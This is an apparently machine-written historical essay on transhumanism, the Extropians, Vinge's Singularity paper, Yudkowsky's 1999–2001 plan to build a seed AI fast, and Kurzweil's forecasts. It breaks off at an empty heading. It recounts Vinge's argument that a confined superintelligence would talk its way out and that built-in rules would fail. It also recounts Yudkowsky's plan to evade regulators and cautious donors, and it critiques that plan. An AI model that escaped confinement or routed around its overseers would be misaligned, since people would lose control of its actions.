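# Transhumanism and the push to accelerate technology in the 2000s, and why both faded

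## Transhumanist ideas and organisations before 2000

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing, death and present human intelligence. It became an organised movement in the late 1980s, when two graduate students in California started a magazine about it. Over the next two decades a few thousand people joined transhumanist mailing lists, associations and conferences, and some of them set out to create a superhuman intelligence as fast as they could. By the mid-2010s the movement's main associations had closed or shrunk, its leading artificial intelligence group had shifted its focus from building AI quickly to making it safe, and many members had moved to other causes and careers. People have since begun to argue again for accelerating technology, mostly under other names.

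### The technologies

In a list of frequently asked questions written for the movement, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) defined transhumanism as both a movement and a field of study. The movement holds that it is possible and desirable to improve the human condition fundamentally, above all by giving people wide access to technologies that end ageing and enhance their minds and bodies. The field studies the potential benefits and dangers of those technologies.

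Bostrom argued that to lengthen healthy life by a large amount, medicine would have to slow ageing or replace worn-out cells and tissues, not just cure diseases one by one.

Cryonics is the storage of legally dead people at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, −196 °C, in the hope that future doctors can repair both the freezing damage and whatever killed them. Its supporters assume that memory and personality lie in the physical structure of the brain, so a person could be revived if enough of that structure survived.

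The engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986), describing machines that would build objects by placing molecules precisely. The central device, the "assembler", would use microscopic, computer-controlled robotic arms to hold reactive molecules in position and add them to a workpiece step by step. An assembler could also build a copy of itself, so a few would soon become very many. Supporters pointed to the ribosome, the part of a living cell that joins amino acids into proteins in a set order, as a natural machine of roughly this kind.

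Uploading means copying a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Someone would scan a brain finely enough to record how its hundred billion or so neurons connect, combine that map with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the resulting simulation on a very powerful computer.

These proposals leaned on one another. Mature nanotechnology was supposed to repair frozen brains, scan living ones and clear the damage of old age out of the body. Anyone who believed in assemblers therefore had reason to believe in most of the rest, and a setback for assemblers would hurt all of it. (Uploading had a fallback, since an electron microscope might scan a brain slice by slice.)

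### From Julian Huxley to the Extropians

According to Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), the biologist Julian Huxley appears to have been the first to use the word "transhumanism", in an essay in a 1957 book, for the belief that humanity could transcend itself as a species. But the essay contains almost nothing that a later transhumanist would recognise as a programme. The anthropologist Abou Farman notes in *Transhumanism* (2022) that it leaves out space travel, reproductive technology and machinery, all of which Huxley and his circle speculated about elsewhere, and focuses on the inner life and "techniques of spiritual development".

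Transhumanism's practical side came from cryonics. Robert Ettinger, an American physics teacher, launched the idea in *The Prospect of Immortality* (1962). Few people signed up. Two early cryonics organisations went bankrupt and let their frozen patients thaw, which gave cryonics a reputation as a macabre scam. Yet it gave people with unusual hopes for technology something to do together, and Farman treats it as the movement's gathering point. It drew in biologists, space enthusiasts, science-fiction readers and, importantly for what followed, computer scientists.

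Another forerunner was the Iranian-born futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030. In the 1960s he taught courses on the future at New York's New School for Social Research, and he used "transhuman" to mean a "transitional human", someone on the way to a later stage of evolution. He called his politics "upwing", meaning neither left nor right, and supported automated work, world government and direct electronic democracy. He counted plastic surgery, constant travel and the rejection of traditional family values among the signs that someone was already transhuman. Bostrom writes that FM-2030 never explained why surgery or travel should bring anyone closer to posthumanity.

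These groups had little contact with each other until the late 1980s. Max O'Connor, a British philosophy graduate who had helped to start cryonics in England, moved to the University of Southern California and changed his name to Max More, as a reminder always to improve. He and Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, launched the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. The first issue ran to 50 copies, according to *The Extropian Creed* by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Bell had coined "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. More later defined it as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, vitality, diversity, opportunity and capacity for growth. Nobody could measure extropy in this sense, but it served as a metaphor and a rallying symbol for its adherents, who called themselves Extropians.

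The magazine grew into the Extropy Institute. *Extropy Institute* (More, 1997), a mission statement, dated the founding to 1992, but *Next Steps*, the 2006 letter in which the Institute's president, Natasha Vita-More, announced its closure, dated it to 1990. Most histories give 1992. The organisation was small, with 165 attendees at its third conference, held in San Jose in August 1997. Full membership cost $95 a year.

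Far more people knew the Extropians through their email list, which started in 1991. In *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, the sociologist James Hughes (2002) estimated that the main list and its offshoots had attracted thousands of subscribers, most of whom had never met another Extropian. The more thoughtful regulars of the mid-1990s, according to Bostrom, included the economist Robin Hanson, the programmer Hal Finney (later one of the first users of Bitcoin), Alexander "Sasha" Chislenko and Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden. Bostrom says the quality of the postings varied a great deal, but he thinks the best discussions of future technology were well ahead of anything in print.

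The list's politics were libertarian. In the early 1990s, More's "Extropian Principles" were boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. The last drew on the belief of the economist Friedrich Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand that free markets produce order without anyone in charge. In 1991 the magazine carried an essay by Bell on privately produced law and one by More titled "Order Without Orderers". *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, described a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult" whose members wanted to privatise the oceans and the air.

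More himself moved away from this. In version 3.0 of the Principles he replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society", and he argued that an Extropian need not be a libertarian. Most of his readers kept their views. In a poll of list participants in early 2002, 56% chose "libertarian" or "anarchist/self-governance" as their politics; more than 80% were male and more than half were under 30. The respondents were self-selected, so the figures are rough, but they fit everything else known about the list. Hughes, who reports them, was a left-leaning critic of the Extropians and helped to run a rival association.

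These politics implied that technology would advance faster if the state, seen as the main obstacle to progress, got out of the way. According to Hughes, the Extropians sometimes discussed catastrophes that new technology might cause, but generally dismissed them as easy to fix or as acceptable given the rewards. Hans Moravec, a roboticist on the Institute's board, went further. Asked what the rise of intelligent robots would mean for ordinary people, he answered that it hardly mattered, because "they're going to be left behind like the second stage of a rocket".

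### The intelligence explosion and the Singularity

Moravec's ideas about robots belonged to an older line of argument. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century, probably out of vast artificial neural circuits.

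Good's argument is weaker than his word "unquestionably" suggests. Its premises imply that the machine could improve on its own design, but not how quickly, or how far the improvements would go before new ones became too hard to find. An explosion requires each gain in intelligence to make the next one easier, or at least not much harder, and Good assumes this without arguing for it. Much of the later dispute about fast and slow progress in AI is about this assumption.

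Good's paper also offers support to both sides of the argument about haste. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. But when Good called that machine the last invention people need ever make, he added the condition that it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often leave out this condition when they repeat the passage. Bostrom's history of the movement ends the quotation just before it.

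Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, quoted the condition and thought it hopeless. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, predicted that within thirty years people would be able to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. So that the date could not be postponed indefinitely, Vinge added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four possible routes: a computer that "wakes up", a network that does, a close union of human and computer, or biological improvement of the brain. Once greater intelligence was driving progress, it would create still greater intelligence, and do so faster. He called this point the Singularity, a word the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had used in 1958 when recalling a conversation with John von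 Neumann about accelerating technology.

Transhumanists often read the essay as a promise, but a good half of it is a warning. Vinge wrote of a runaway "beyond any hope of control" and listed the physical extinction of the human race as one possible result, perhaps not even the most frightening. He then went through the available defences:

- Laws against building such machines would fail, because every advance in automation brings so large an economic or military advantage that a ban only ensures someone else gets there first.
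- Physical confinement, which Drexler favoured, would fail because of the difference in speed. A prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers would sooner or later come up with "helpful advice" that happened to open the door.
- Rules built into the machine would fail as well. Rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than an unrestricted rival, and competition would favour the rival.

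Two of these three arguments rest on competition. Mark Fisher and John Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, count competition as one of three mechanisms in Vinge's case, alongside steady acceleration and the intelligence explosion. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), they note that it was missing from his first published statement of the idea, in 1983. The argument from competition is a claim about people and governments, and Vinge's essay supports it with no example of a ban that failed. It also, awkwardly, gives anyone who accepts that the technology is both dangerous and unstoppable a reason to build it first.

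Vinge did not draw that conclusion. He hoped for a while that "intelligence amplification", the use of networks and interfaces to make people smarter, would be safer, but admitted that he could not show it was. He was also not certain that the Singularity would come. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the computers of 1993 might have been ten billion times less powerful than the brain. In that case, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and the Singularity would never happen.

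The idea spread quickly among the Extropians. In the 2002 poll, respondents expected the next event that would "radically reshape the future of humanity" to come in 2017 on average, and only 21% expected no such event. By then, people were using "Singularity" to mean several different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, distinguished three of these meanings in a 2007 post for the blog of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

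One meaning of "the singularity" is accelerating change, the idea that new technology speeds up further technological development, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change in the next few decades. In the strong version, progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, that forecasters can use to predict when a given invention will arrive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of this view.

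Another meaning of "singularity" is the event horizon, the sense Vinge himself used. On this view, once minds smarter than ours shape events, the future becomes stranger than anything people can picture. In the strong version, people can't predict it at all, just as they couldn't predict where the chess computer Deep Blue would move unless they played chess as well as Deep Blue.

The remaining meaning is Good's intelligence explosion, which Yudkowsky favoured. Its strong claim is that each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until the process reaches physical limits.

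Yudkowsky argued that the modest versions of the three ideas support each other, while the strong versions conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people. The forecaster assumes that progress will keep its old pace after that arrival, which contradicts the explosion thesis, and that we can say something definite about the period, which contradicts the horizon thesis. Bostrom made a related point in his FAQ when he wrote that a sudden change need not be unpredictable, and that anyone who claims both needs a separate argument for each. Vinge's essay mixes all three ideas. It takes its dates from a hardware trend, its mechanism from Good and its tone from the horizon thesis.

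The theses implied different courses of action. Someone who trusts the curves can wait, or at most campaign against whatever might slow progress. If the explosion thesis is right, nearly everything depends on who builds the first self-improving machine and what its goals are, and a handful of programmers could matter more than a mass movement. The horizon thesis gives the least guidance, since it is hard to plan for a world one can know nothing about.

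### The World Transhumanist Association

Some people who shared these ideas disliked the Extropians. The list had a reputation for abuse of anyone who disagreed, and some women left it, saying its style of argument was adolescent and hyper-masculine. European transhumanists were also much less attached to free-market anarchism than the Americans. In early 1998 Bostrom and the British utilitarian thinker David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association for transhumanists of every political persuasion. (Hughes dates it to 1997. Farman places it after the break-up of the Extropy Institute, which cannot be right, since the Institute lasted until 2006.) Bostrom writes that the founders also wanted a more mature and academically respectable transhumanism, free of the "cultishness" that critics saw in earlier gatherings. They started a scholarly online journal to that end.

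The new association was only a partial break from the Extropians. In August 1998 Bostrom (1998) was posting draft answers for its FAQ to the Extropians list, and More contributed to its founding documents, as did Sandberg and the feminist and disability rights activist Kathryn Aegis. Pearce brought his own concern, abolishing suffering in humans and animals through drugs and, later, genetic engineering.

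The association's Transhumanist Declaration makes seven short points. It says that technology will change humanity radically and that people should study the changes in advance. It holds that openness to new technology will serve people better than bans, and that those who wish to extend their own capacities have a moral right to do so. It says that planning for the future must allow for dramatic progress, and that it would be a tragedy to lose the benefits to technophobia and needless prohibition, and also a tragedy if intelligent life went extinct in a disaster or war involving advanced technology. The last two points call for forums where people can debate what to do, a social order that can carry out responsible decisions, and the well-being of all sentient beings, including artificial minds. The Declaration commits transhumanists to no party or programme.

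Hughes contrasts the Declaration point by point with the Extropian Principles. The Extropians had a principle of optimism but none about disaster. They put the individual first, whereas the Declaration prioritises the welfare of all sentient beings, and they saw no need for the kind of collective decisions its sixth point requires. But the new association did not advocate slowing technology down. It answered the worry that only the rich would benefit mostly by arguing that new technologies get cheaper, and it suggested taxation and public services if a society found the remaining gap unacceptable. By 1999, however, one of the movement's two main bodies had written the possibility of extinction into its founding statement.

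### The word "accelerationist"

Few of these people would have called themselves accelerationists, a label that mostly came later and had separate origins. But the idea was already present in Max More's definition of transhumanism as a set of philosophies that seek the "continuation and acceleration" of the evolution of intelligent life.

The critical theorist Benjamin Noys borrowed the word "accelerationism" from the science-fiction writer Roger Zelazny around 2010 to name a strand of philosophy he was attacking. It went back to Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who in 1970s France had asked whether the way out of capitalism might be to push its disruptive forces further. At the University of Warwick in the 1990s, the philosopher Nick Land and the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a collective formed in 1995, took up that idea and celebrated capital and machines breaking free of human control.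 They wrote "theory-fiction" that mixed philosophy with cyberpunk and the occult. Although it came from the same decade, their work had little in common with More's self-improvement or Bostrom's FAQ except an interest in computers.

Accelerationism also had a left-wing version. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published a "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics". In a book two years later, they argued for full use of automation, a shorter working week and a universal basic income as steps beyond capitalism, but by then they had stopped using the word "accelerationism". The word has been more closely associated with transhumanism only since 2022, when effective accelerationism, an online movement for building AI and other technology as fast as possible, adopted it in its name.

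## The plan to build superhuman AI as fast as possible, 1996–2001

Eliezer Yudkowsky decided as a teenager to be one of the few programmers who might set off an intelligence explosion. At 17, he announced his new essay, "Staring into the Singularity", to the Extropians list in a message titled *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996). In the essay, he mainly argued that people cannot comprehend beings smarter than themselves, so discussing life after the Singularity is useless. He offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible.

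He backed this with arithmetic. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years because engineers put two years of thought into each new generation of chips. Now suppose AIs as clever as the engineers take over, and run on the chips they design. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so in theory computing speed becomes infinite four years after AI reaches human level.

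The sum comes to four years only if every doubling takes the same amount of thought and nothing else. Chips also need factories and experiments, which don't speed up just because the designer thinks faster. Gordon Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ*, an undated guide for newcomers, made the same argument and added nanotechnology to get around the problem of factories. Yudkowsky later pointed out that the cost of a chip factory kept doubling along with the power of the chips. That suggests each step was getting harder, but he concluded that someone had to keep demand for computers strong.

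In April 1999 Yudkowsky started a mailing list for people who wanted to bring the Singularity about rather than discuss it. *LIST* (Yudkowsky, 1999), his announcement and charter, described its members as interested in the Singularity "as fast as possible". He had heard complaints that the Extropians list had too little practical discussion, nobody with the resources to do anything, and too many poor posts. So he vetted every applicant for time, brains, influence or money. He thought brains were in oversupply, and he was ready to relax the standards for "any random millionaire" with a passing interest.

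Yudkowsky also barred members from discussing philosophy or ethics, except in passing, or whether a given future was desirable in principle. He considered these questions legitimate but sent them back to the Extropians list. As a result, the people trying hardest to hurry the Singularity had a forum where the case for hurrying it was off topic.

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky published two longer documents. One of them, *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), redefined "Singularitarian". The word had meant someone who believed a Singularity would happen, and he wanted it to mean someone who thinks creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to that end. The Singularity had to come about through technology, with no mysticism in the engineering. A Singularitarian also had to be willing to share whatever fate it brought to everyone else, which excluded anyone who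 hoped to be the first uploaded mind and leave the rest of humanity behind.

### The steps of the Plan

The other document was *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), which he believed was the first attempt to sketch a complete path. The goal was a seed AI, a program that starts below human level but can rewrite itself until it surpasses people. He had described such a program in a 1998 paper, "Coding a Transhuman AI", and he made the Plan by working backwards from it. The steps ran as follows:

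1. Programmers would write Flare, a new programming language. It would store both programs and data in XML, a text format that lets anyone attach extra labels to any item, so that people or other programs could annotate a piece of code with facts about what it does.
2. Yudkowsky would design Aicore, a general framework for AI. Developers would plug in "domdules", or domain modules, each for one subject such as cash flow. A domdule would hold data structures that represent the subject and small routines that notice simple facts about it. Aicore would supply the general machinery for goals, causes and analogies, with which the system could understand designs in that subject and invent new ones.
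3. Both projects would be open source, meaning that anyone could use and change the code for free. Companies would build an industry on top of them, at first by selling tools that helped programmers to write and debug software.
4. Copies of Aicore around the world would share the tricks they had learned through a "Planetary AI Pool".
5. Once the system understood Flare programs and raw machine code equally well, it would become a self-optimising compiler. An ordinary compiler translates a program into instructions for the machine. This one would also grasp what the program was for and rewrite it to run faster, and it could do the same to itself.
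6. A central team would turn the best version of Aicore into the seed AI, called Elisson, with every part of the design explained in a form that Elisson could work on.
7. When Elisson showed enough promise, the team would quietly rent the best available supercomputer for a few days, at a cost of perhaps a couple of million dollars.

Yudkowsky expected the AI to pass the human level without stopping, and then to need a few days, or at most a few weeks, to develop molecular nanotechnology in a small laboratory. He thought assemblers would multiply in secret until there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and put down riots, and that after that nobody would have to die.

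The middle steps of the plan were more practical. Yudkowsky thought a mind was far too complex for any single project with realistic funding, so the work had to be spread across an industry, which would need customers. Companies would pay for AI that helped programmers because it would cut the cost of software. Developing it would also be practice for building an AI that had to understand its own code. People have a visual cortex for sight but no similar part of the brain for source code, and Yudkowsky compared the human programmer to a blind painter. He thought a program with a "codic cortex" could do much better.

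None of this existed. Flare was half a megabyte of notes with no finished design, and he confessed to "aggravated vaporware" for describing it at all. He described Aicore as simply an idea.

### Eurisko

His confidence came largely from Eurisko, a program that the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It ran on heuristics, rules of thumb such as "investigate extreme cases". Lenat wrote the heuristics in the same form as everything else the program worked on, so Eurisko could apply them to each other, changing some and inventing new ones. In 1981 Lenat used it to design a fleet for a national tournament of a space-war game, and won. The organisers changed the rules, and he won again in 1982. Eurisko also came up with new designs for parts of computer chips.

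Yudkowsky called Lenat's Eurisko the best existing example of a seed AI, and of any AI. He argued that only Lenat had attempted a whole mind, while other researchers had tried to capture single aspects of thought. He found this comforting because the one relevant attempt "did pretty well", so there was no long history of failure to explain away.

Eurisko was weak evidence, though, because it was a single attempt from nearly twenty years earlier and nobody could get the source code to repeat it. It had also stopped improving, and Lenat had guided much of its progress himself by picking out promising results. One heuristic rose to the top of the program's rankings by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable. Lenat concluded that such programs run out of discoveries unless they know a great deal about the world, and in 1984 he began Cyc,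 a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. So Eurisko is evidence that a program can improve some of its own rules, but also that the improvement can run out, which is the gap in Good's argument. Yudkowsky had the same worry about the Planetary AI Pool, wondering whether it would make all the easy gains in its first two days and then produce nothing interesting.

### Dates, money and control

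The Plan's target date was 2010, or preferably 2005. Yudkowsky chose these dates because he wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology, not because he had estimated how long an AI would take to build. He compared technologies by their "CRNS" time, for "current rate, no Singularity", which is the date when a technology would arrive if nobody made a special effort and no other breakthrough intervened. On this measure, he put nanotechnology at 2010 or earlier, AI at 2020, and uploading at 2040. The Plan therefore had to bring AI forward by at least ten years.

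He expected Flare to go public within a year and Aicore to do something impressive after two or three. A version fit for business would take another year, so he thought there would be few users before 2004. That left six years before the deadline for the hardest parts of the Plan, the self-optimising compiler and the seed AI, and he thought it pointless to schedule those.

The initial staff was two people, a developer for Flare and Yudkowsky for Aicore. He guessed that $100,000 would get the work started and that $300,000 would keep it going for three years. He compared this with the $404,000 that the Foresight Institute, Drexler's nanotechnology nonprofit, had spent in 1997. About $10 million would pay for full teams of developers and writers. He thought that with $100 million to $1 billion, the organisation "should definitely be able to make it to the Singularity", though he was less sure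 it would beat the deadline. He hoped to raise the money from Silicon Valley millionaires.

Yudkowsky thought a lot about who might obstruct the project. He wanted the general public not to hear of it until it was over, but doubted this was possible. If the American government passed hostile laws, he thought the programmers could move to Australia or China, or go underground and submit their code anonymously. He most feared a board of wealthy donors who lost their nerve just before the final run, or who demanded something like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which he considered unworkable. To guard against this, he wanted the organisation to publish its accounts and code so that the engineers could leave and start again elsewhere.

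He wrote that he would decide what the AI wanted ("Well, me, of course"), or, more generally, that whoever knew most about the seed AI would. He thought such a person was unlikely to do anything blatantly suicidal, and "that's enough for me". He did want later versions of Aicore to have a safe goal system in case one of them took off unexpectedly. But the organisational safeguards protected the project from people who might slow it down, and hardly at all from its own engineers' mistakes. He admitted that engineers could make mistakes, but thought politicians and voters would make worse ones.

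### The race against nanotechnology

In the Plan, Yudkowsky's main reason for haste was that he expected nanotechnology to lead to war. He argued that nuclear weapons have built-in limits that made it possible to get through the Cold War, and that weapons made by assemblers would lack such limits. He thought powerful organisations would race for the military uses and then attack or blackmail everyone else. He expected most people to die, and possibly everyone. He admitted that he found it difficult to visualise how the world would get from the first assemblers to the war, and that he knew of no good account of the stages in between.

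In the *Principles*, he rejected the obvious alternative of slowing nanotechnology down, for four reasons. He argued that a ban in the democracies would leave development to rogue states and terrorists, and that any law against nanotechnology would soon extend to AI. He also argued that transhumanists would waste their strength trying to block each other's favourite technologies, and that AI might need nanotechnology for its hardware. The point about rogue states is the most serious, but it shows only that a ban would eventually fail. A delay of several years would still have been very useful to him, because he needed to gain ten.

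Yudkowsky proposed checking such choices by listing the possible futures, giving each one a value, multiplying that value by the future's probability under a given action, and adding up the results. In his example, one action leads to "nanowar" with 30% probability and to the Singularity with 50%. Another leads to nanowar with 20% and to the Singularity with 45%. He assigned no values, but if the Singularity has a value of *s*, nanowar has a value of −*w*, and everything else counts as zero, the riskier action is worth 0.5*s* − 0.3*w* and the more cautious one 0.45*s* − 0.2*w*. The cautious action is then better if *w* is more than half of *s*.

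The trouble is that this gives "the Singularity" a single value, as if it could only go one way. Let *q* be the probability that it goes well, and suppose that a bad one is as terrible as nanowar. There are two cases:

- If haste takes probability away from nanowar, it is worth it however small *q* is, because a poor chance is better than certain ruin.
- If haste takes probability away from futures in which people survive and build AI later, it is worth it only when *q* is greater than *w*/(*s* + *w*). With equal stakes, that means better than even odds. If those slower futures are themselves good, the odds have to be better still.

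The argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether the world is otherwise doomed, and Yudkowsky thought it was. His projection of the future without intervention ended in destruction by nanotechnological weapons, so he concluded that "we can't afford to be picky, at all" about the kind of Singularity. That conclusion follows from the premise, but the premise rested on dates he had pieced together from expert guesses and news of breakthroughs, and no assembler had been built by the end of 2010.

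He had a fallback argument that did not depend on the date. He wrote in the *Principles* that someone will sooner or later create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and people can only choose which comes first. He argued that waiting would not change those options, and meanwhile 150,000 people were dying every day. The deaths are a real reason not to delay, but the claim that waiting would not change the options is much weaker. It assumes that a superintelligence built in fifty years would be no safer than one built in five, which is wrong if people can use the time to learn how to build one safely.

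### Intelligence and morality

Yudkowsky thought there was little to learn, because he expected a superintelligence to be good. He wrote in the *Principles* that a superweapon is blindly destructive, whereas "at least intelligence can have conscience". The case for racing against nanotechnology relied on this theory of morality, because without a reason to expect the AI to behave well, winning the race might just replace one disaster with another.

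Yudkowsky's reason was that "intelligence is the essence of morality". He argued that people decide what is right by thinking, and that throughout history they have found that earlier thinkers were wrong. A Neanderthal could not have followed a modern ethical argument. Yudkowsky believed that he would have got everything wrong himself without what he had learned in the previous five years, and that at least as much remained to be learned. A mind far beyond the human level would have learned it, so it would judge what to do better than anyone alive.

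He extended this reasoning to a case in which any superintelligence was certain to exterminate humanity, himself included. He argued that even this "Shiva-Singularity" might be a goal all of humanity could share, because dying in the creation of something better is less pointless than dying of old age. If the superintelligences were right to do it, he also argued, people who became clever enough to understand the question would agree with them. He much preferred a future of endless growth for everyone, which he called Apotheosis, but he refused to hope for one that contradicted "the ultimate good".

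The argument that a more intelligent mind would be more moral is partly sound. Such a mind should make fewer errors of fact and logic, and many moral mistakes come from those errors. But the argument works only if there are moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover, and if the mind would then act on them. The history of human ethics gives little support for the second assumption, because everyone in it had a human brain, with sympathy and shame built in. A machine could understand why people object to being killed and still have no goal that gives it a reason not to kill them.

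Yudkowsky was less sure by April 2001, when he revised the *Principles*. He still called it "probably true" that superintelligent meant super-ethical, but he no longer claimed to know that such ethics would look like kindness or love to a human. He also said there might be no objective morality.

The founders of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence entails greater morality (MIRI, 2024). Yudkowsky then decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and the organisation shifted its focus around 2003. MIRI's account of its history does not mention nanotechnology.

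This is a fair one-sentence summary of his mistake, but it doesn't fully explain why he was in a hurry. In the Plan he called avoiding destruction "the dominant consideration". The omission matters because someone can give up the belief about morality and still keep racing, since even a risky AI may look like the best option if a worse technology is about to arrive. To stop, that person also has to decide that there is time to wait, or that the AI is the greater danger.

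### The Singularity Institute and Webmind

The Plan called for a nonprofit organisation, and Yudkowsky had been looking into how to start one for months. In *History of ExI and Foresight?* (Yudkowsky, 1999), a message to the Extropians list, he asked how the Extropy and Foresight Institutes had found their first members and money. He did not want to run an institute himself. He wrote in the Plan that he lacked a founder's personality, and he invited anyone with energy, charisma and dedication to the Singularity to get in touch.

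Yudkowsky found his co-founders among the Extropians. Sabine Stoeckel, from Bavaria, had joined their mailing list at the end of 1998 and hardly ever posted. In *Introducing another Atkins* (Atkins, 2000), she told its members that she had met her husband, Brian Atkins, there and had moved to the United States in July. The couple and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology. The institute began taking donations in April 2001, once it had tax-exempt status. The mission on its early tax forms was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI whose goals are good for humanity.

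The Institute dropped most of the Plan almost at once. By September 2000 Yudkowsky had marked large parts of it obsolete. In a note at the start of the version he last edited in April 2001, he explained that there might be no need to start an AI industry and that the Institute did not intend to develop its software as open source. A private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. He attributed these changes mainly to a better understanding of the problem, which he set out in a new version of "Coding a Transhuman AI". He now thought the work might take fewer resources than he had expected.

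This reversed his position of a few months earlier, when he had argued that no single project could afford to build a mind and that a private effort would probably be too slow. He changed his view because of a design that existed only on paper, with no working program to test it. He kept the industry as a fallback in case seed AI proved harder than expected. The Institute still went ahead with Flare, formally launching its development in July 2001 under a programmer called Dmitriy Myshkin, but cancelled it in 2003.

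Yudkowsky had also considered starting a company, but decided against it. He thought that investors would insist on keeping the code secret and would want "pretty toys", and that nine out of ten start-ups fail anyway. Ben Goertzel did start one. In the late 1990s he co-founded Intelligenesis, a New York company later renamed Webmind after the AI it was building. Goertzel designed Webmind as a large population of software agents that exchanged information and formed links, and he hoped that general intelligence would emerge from the whole. Meanwhile, the company worked on products that sorted documents and predicted financial markets. The Singularitarians followed it with interest, and Yudkowsky's charter gave comments on Webmind as an example of a suitable post.

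Webmind closed in 2001, after the dot-com crash cut off its investment. Its closure fits Yudkowsky's warning about venture capital, but it is little evidence of whether the design could have worked, because the crash also closed many companies that had never tried to build a mind. Goertzel and some of his colleagues went on to develop a new system, Novamente, and he later became the Singularity Institute's director of research.

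The slogan also changed, with Worley writing in the FAQ that Singularitarians wanted the Singularity "as soon as possible and as safely as possible". He thought building a superhuman AI right away would carry a high risk of disaster, but he expected the risk to fall significantly within a few years as research on Friendly AI progressed. He saw no case for delay. The boldest Singularitarians expected the Singularity between 2005 and 2010, and the most cautious expected it by about 2030. Most agreed that if it had not happened by then, some catastrophe had probably prevented it.

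## Forecasts of accelerating progress and molecular nanotechnology, and how they fared

In 2001, people who argued that the Singularity was a few decades away could point to two technical forecasts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that computing power would keep growing at an ever faster rate, and Eric Drexler predicted machines that would build things molecule by molecule. Both forecasts were detailed enough for others to check later.

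### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that most people expect progress to continue at today's pace, when the pace itself is rising, because engineers use each generation of technology to make the next. He thought the overall rate of progress was doubling about every ten years. On that basis, the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. (Plain doubling every decade gives about 14,800 years. The rest comes from his further assumption that the doubling speeds up.)

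Progress in this general sense has no unit, so nobody can test the figure of 20,000 years. Computing power does have one, calculations per second per $1,000, and Kurzweil offered a small mathematical model of it. He assumed that the power of a computer of a given cost is proportional to *W*, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He also assumed that this knowledge grows in proportion to the computing power available. Together, these mean that *W* grows in proportion to itself:

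d*W*/d*t* = *kW*, so *W* = *W*₀e^(*kt*)

This is ordinary exponential growth, with a fixed doubling time of (ln 2)/*k*. If computing power doubles every 18 months, for example, it doubles ten times in 15 years and grows by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

Kurzweil then added that spending on computers grows exponentially too, which makes knowledge pile up faster still. The growth rate is no longer a constant *k* but *k*e^(*rt*), and the solution becomes

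*W* = *W*₀ exp[(*k*/*r*)(e^(*rt*) − 1)]

This is double exponential growth, an exponential inside an exponential. Suppose that in the 18-month example the growth rate itself doubles over the 15 years. Computing power then grows by a factor of about 22,000 instead of 1,024. (The general solution in Kurzweil's essay contains a slip. It has *t*² in the exponent, which grows more slowly than a double exponential. The curve he fitted to the data is a true double exponential.)

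The data covered 49 calculating machines, from those used in the 1890 US census to the personal computers of the late 1990s. Kurzweil estimated that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2000. His equation projected a doubling time of about eight months by 2050.

These machines belonged to five successive technologies, ending with the integrated circuit. Kurzweil accepted that each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then rapidly, then leveling off. But he argued that when one technology levels off, people have a strong reason to develop the next, so computing as a whole keeps improving exponentially. He expected Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, to end by 2019. Three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would then take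 over.

To turn the curve into dates for AI, he estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He predicted that supercomputers would reach this capacity by 2010, and that $1,000 would buy it by about 2023 and the capacity of all human brains combined by about 2049.

### The dated predictions

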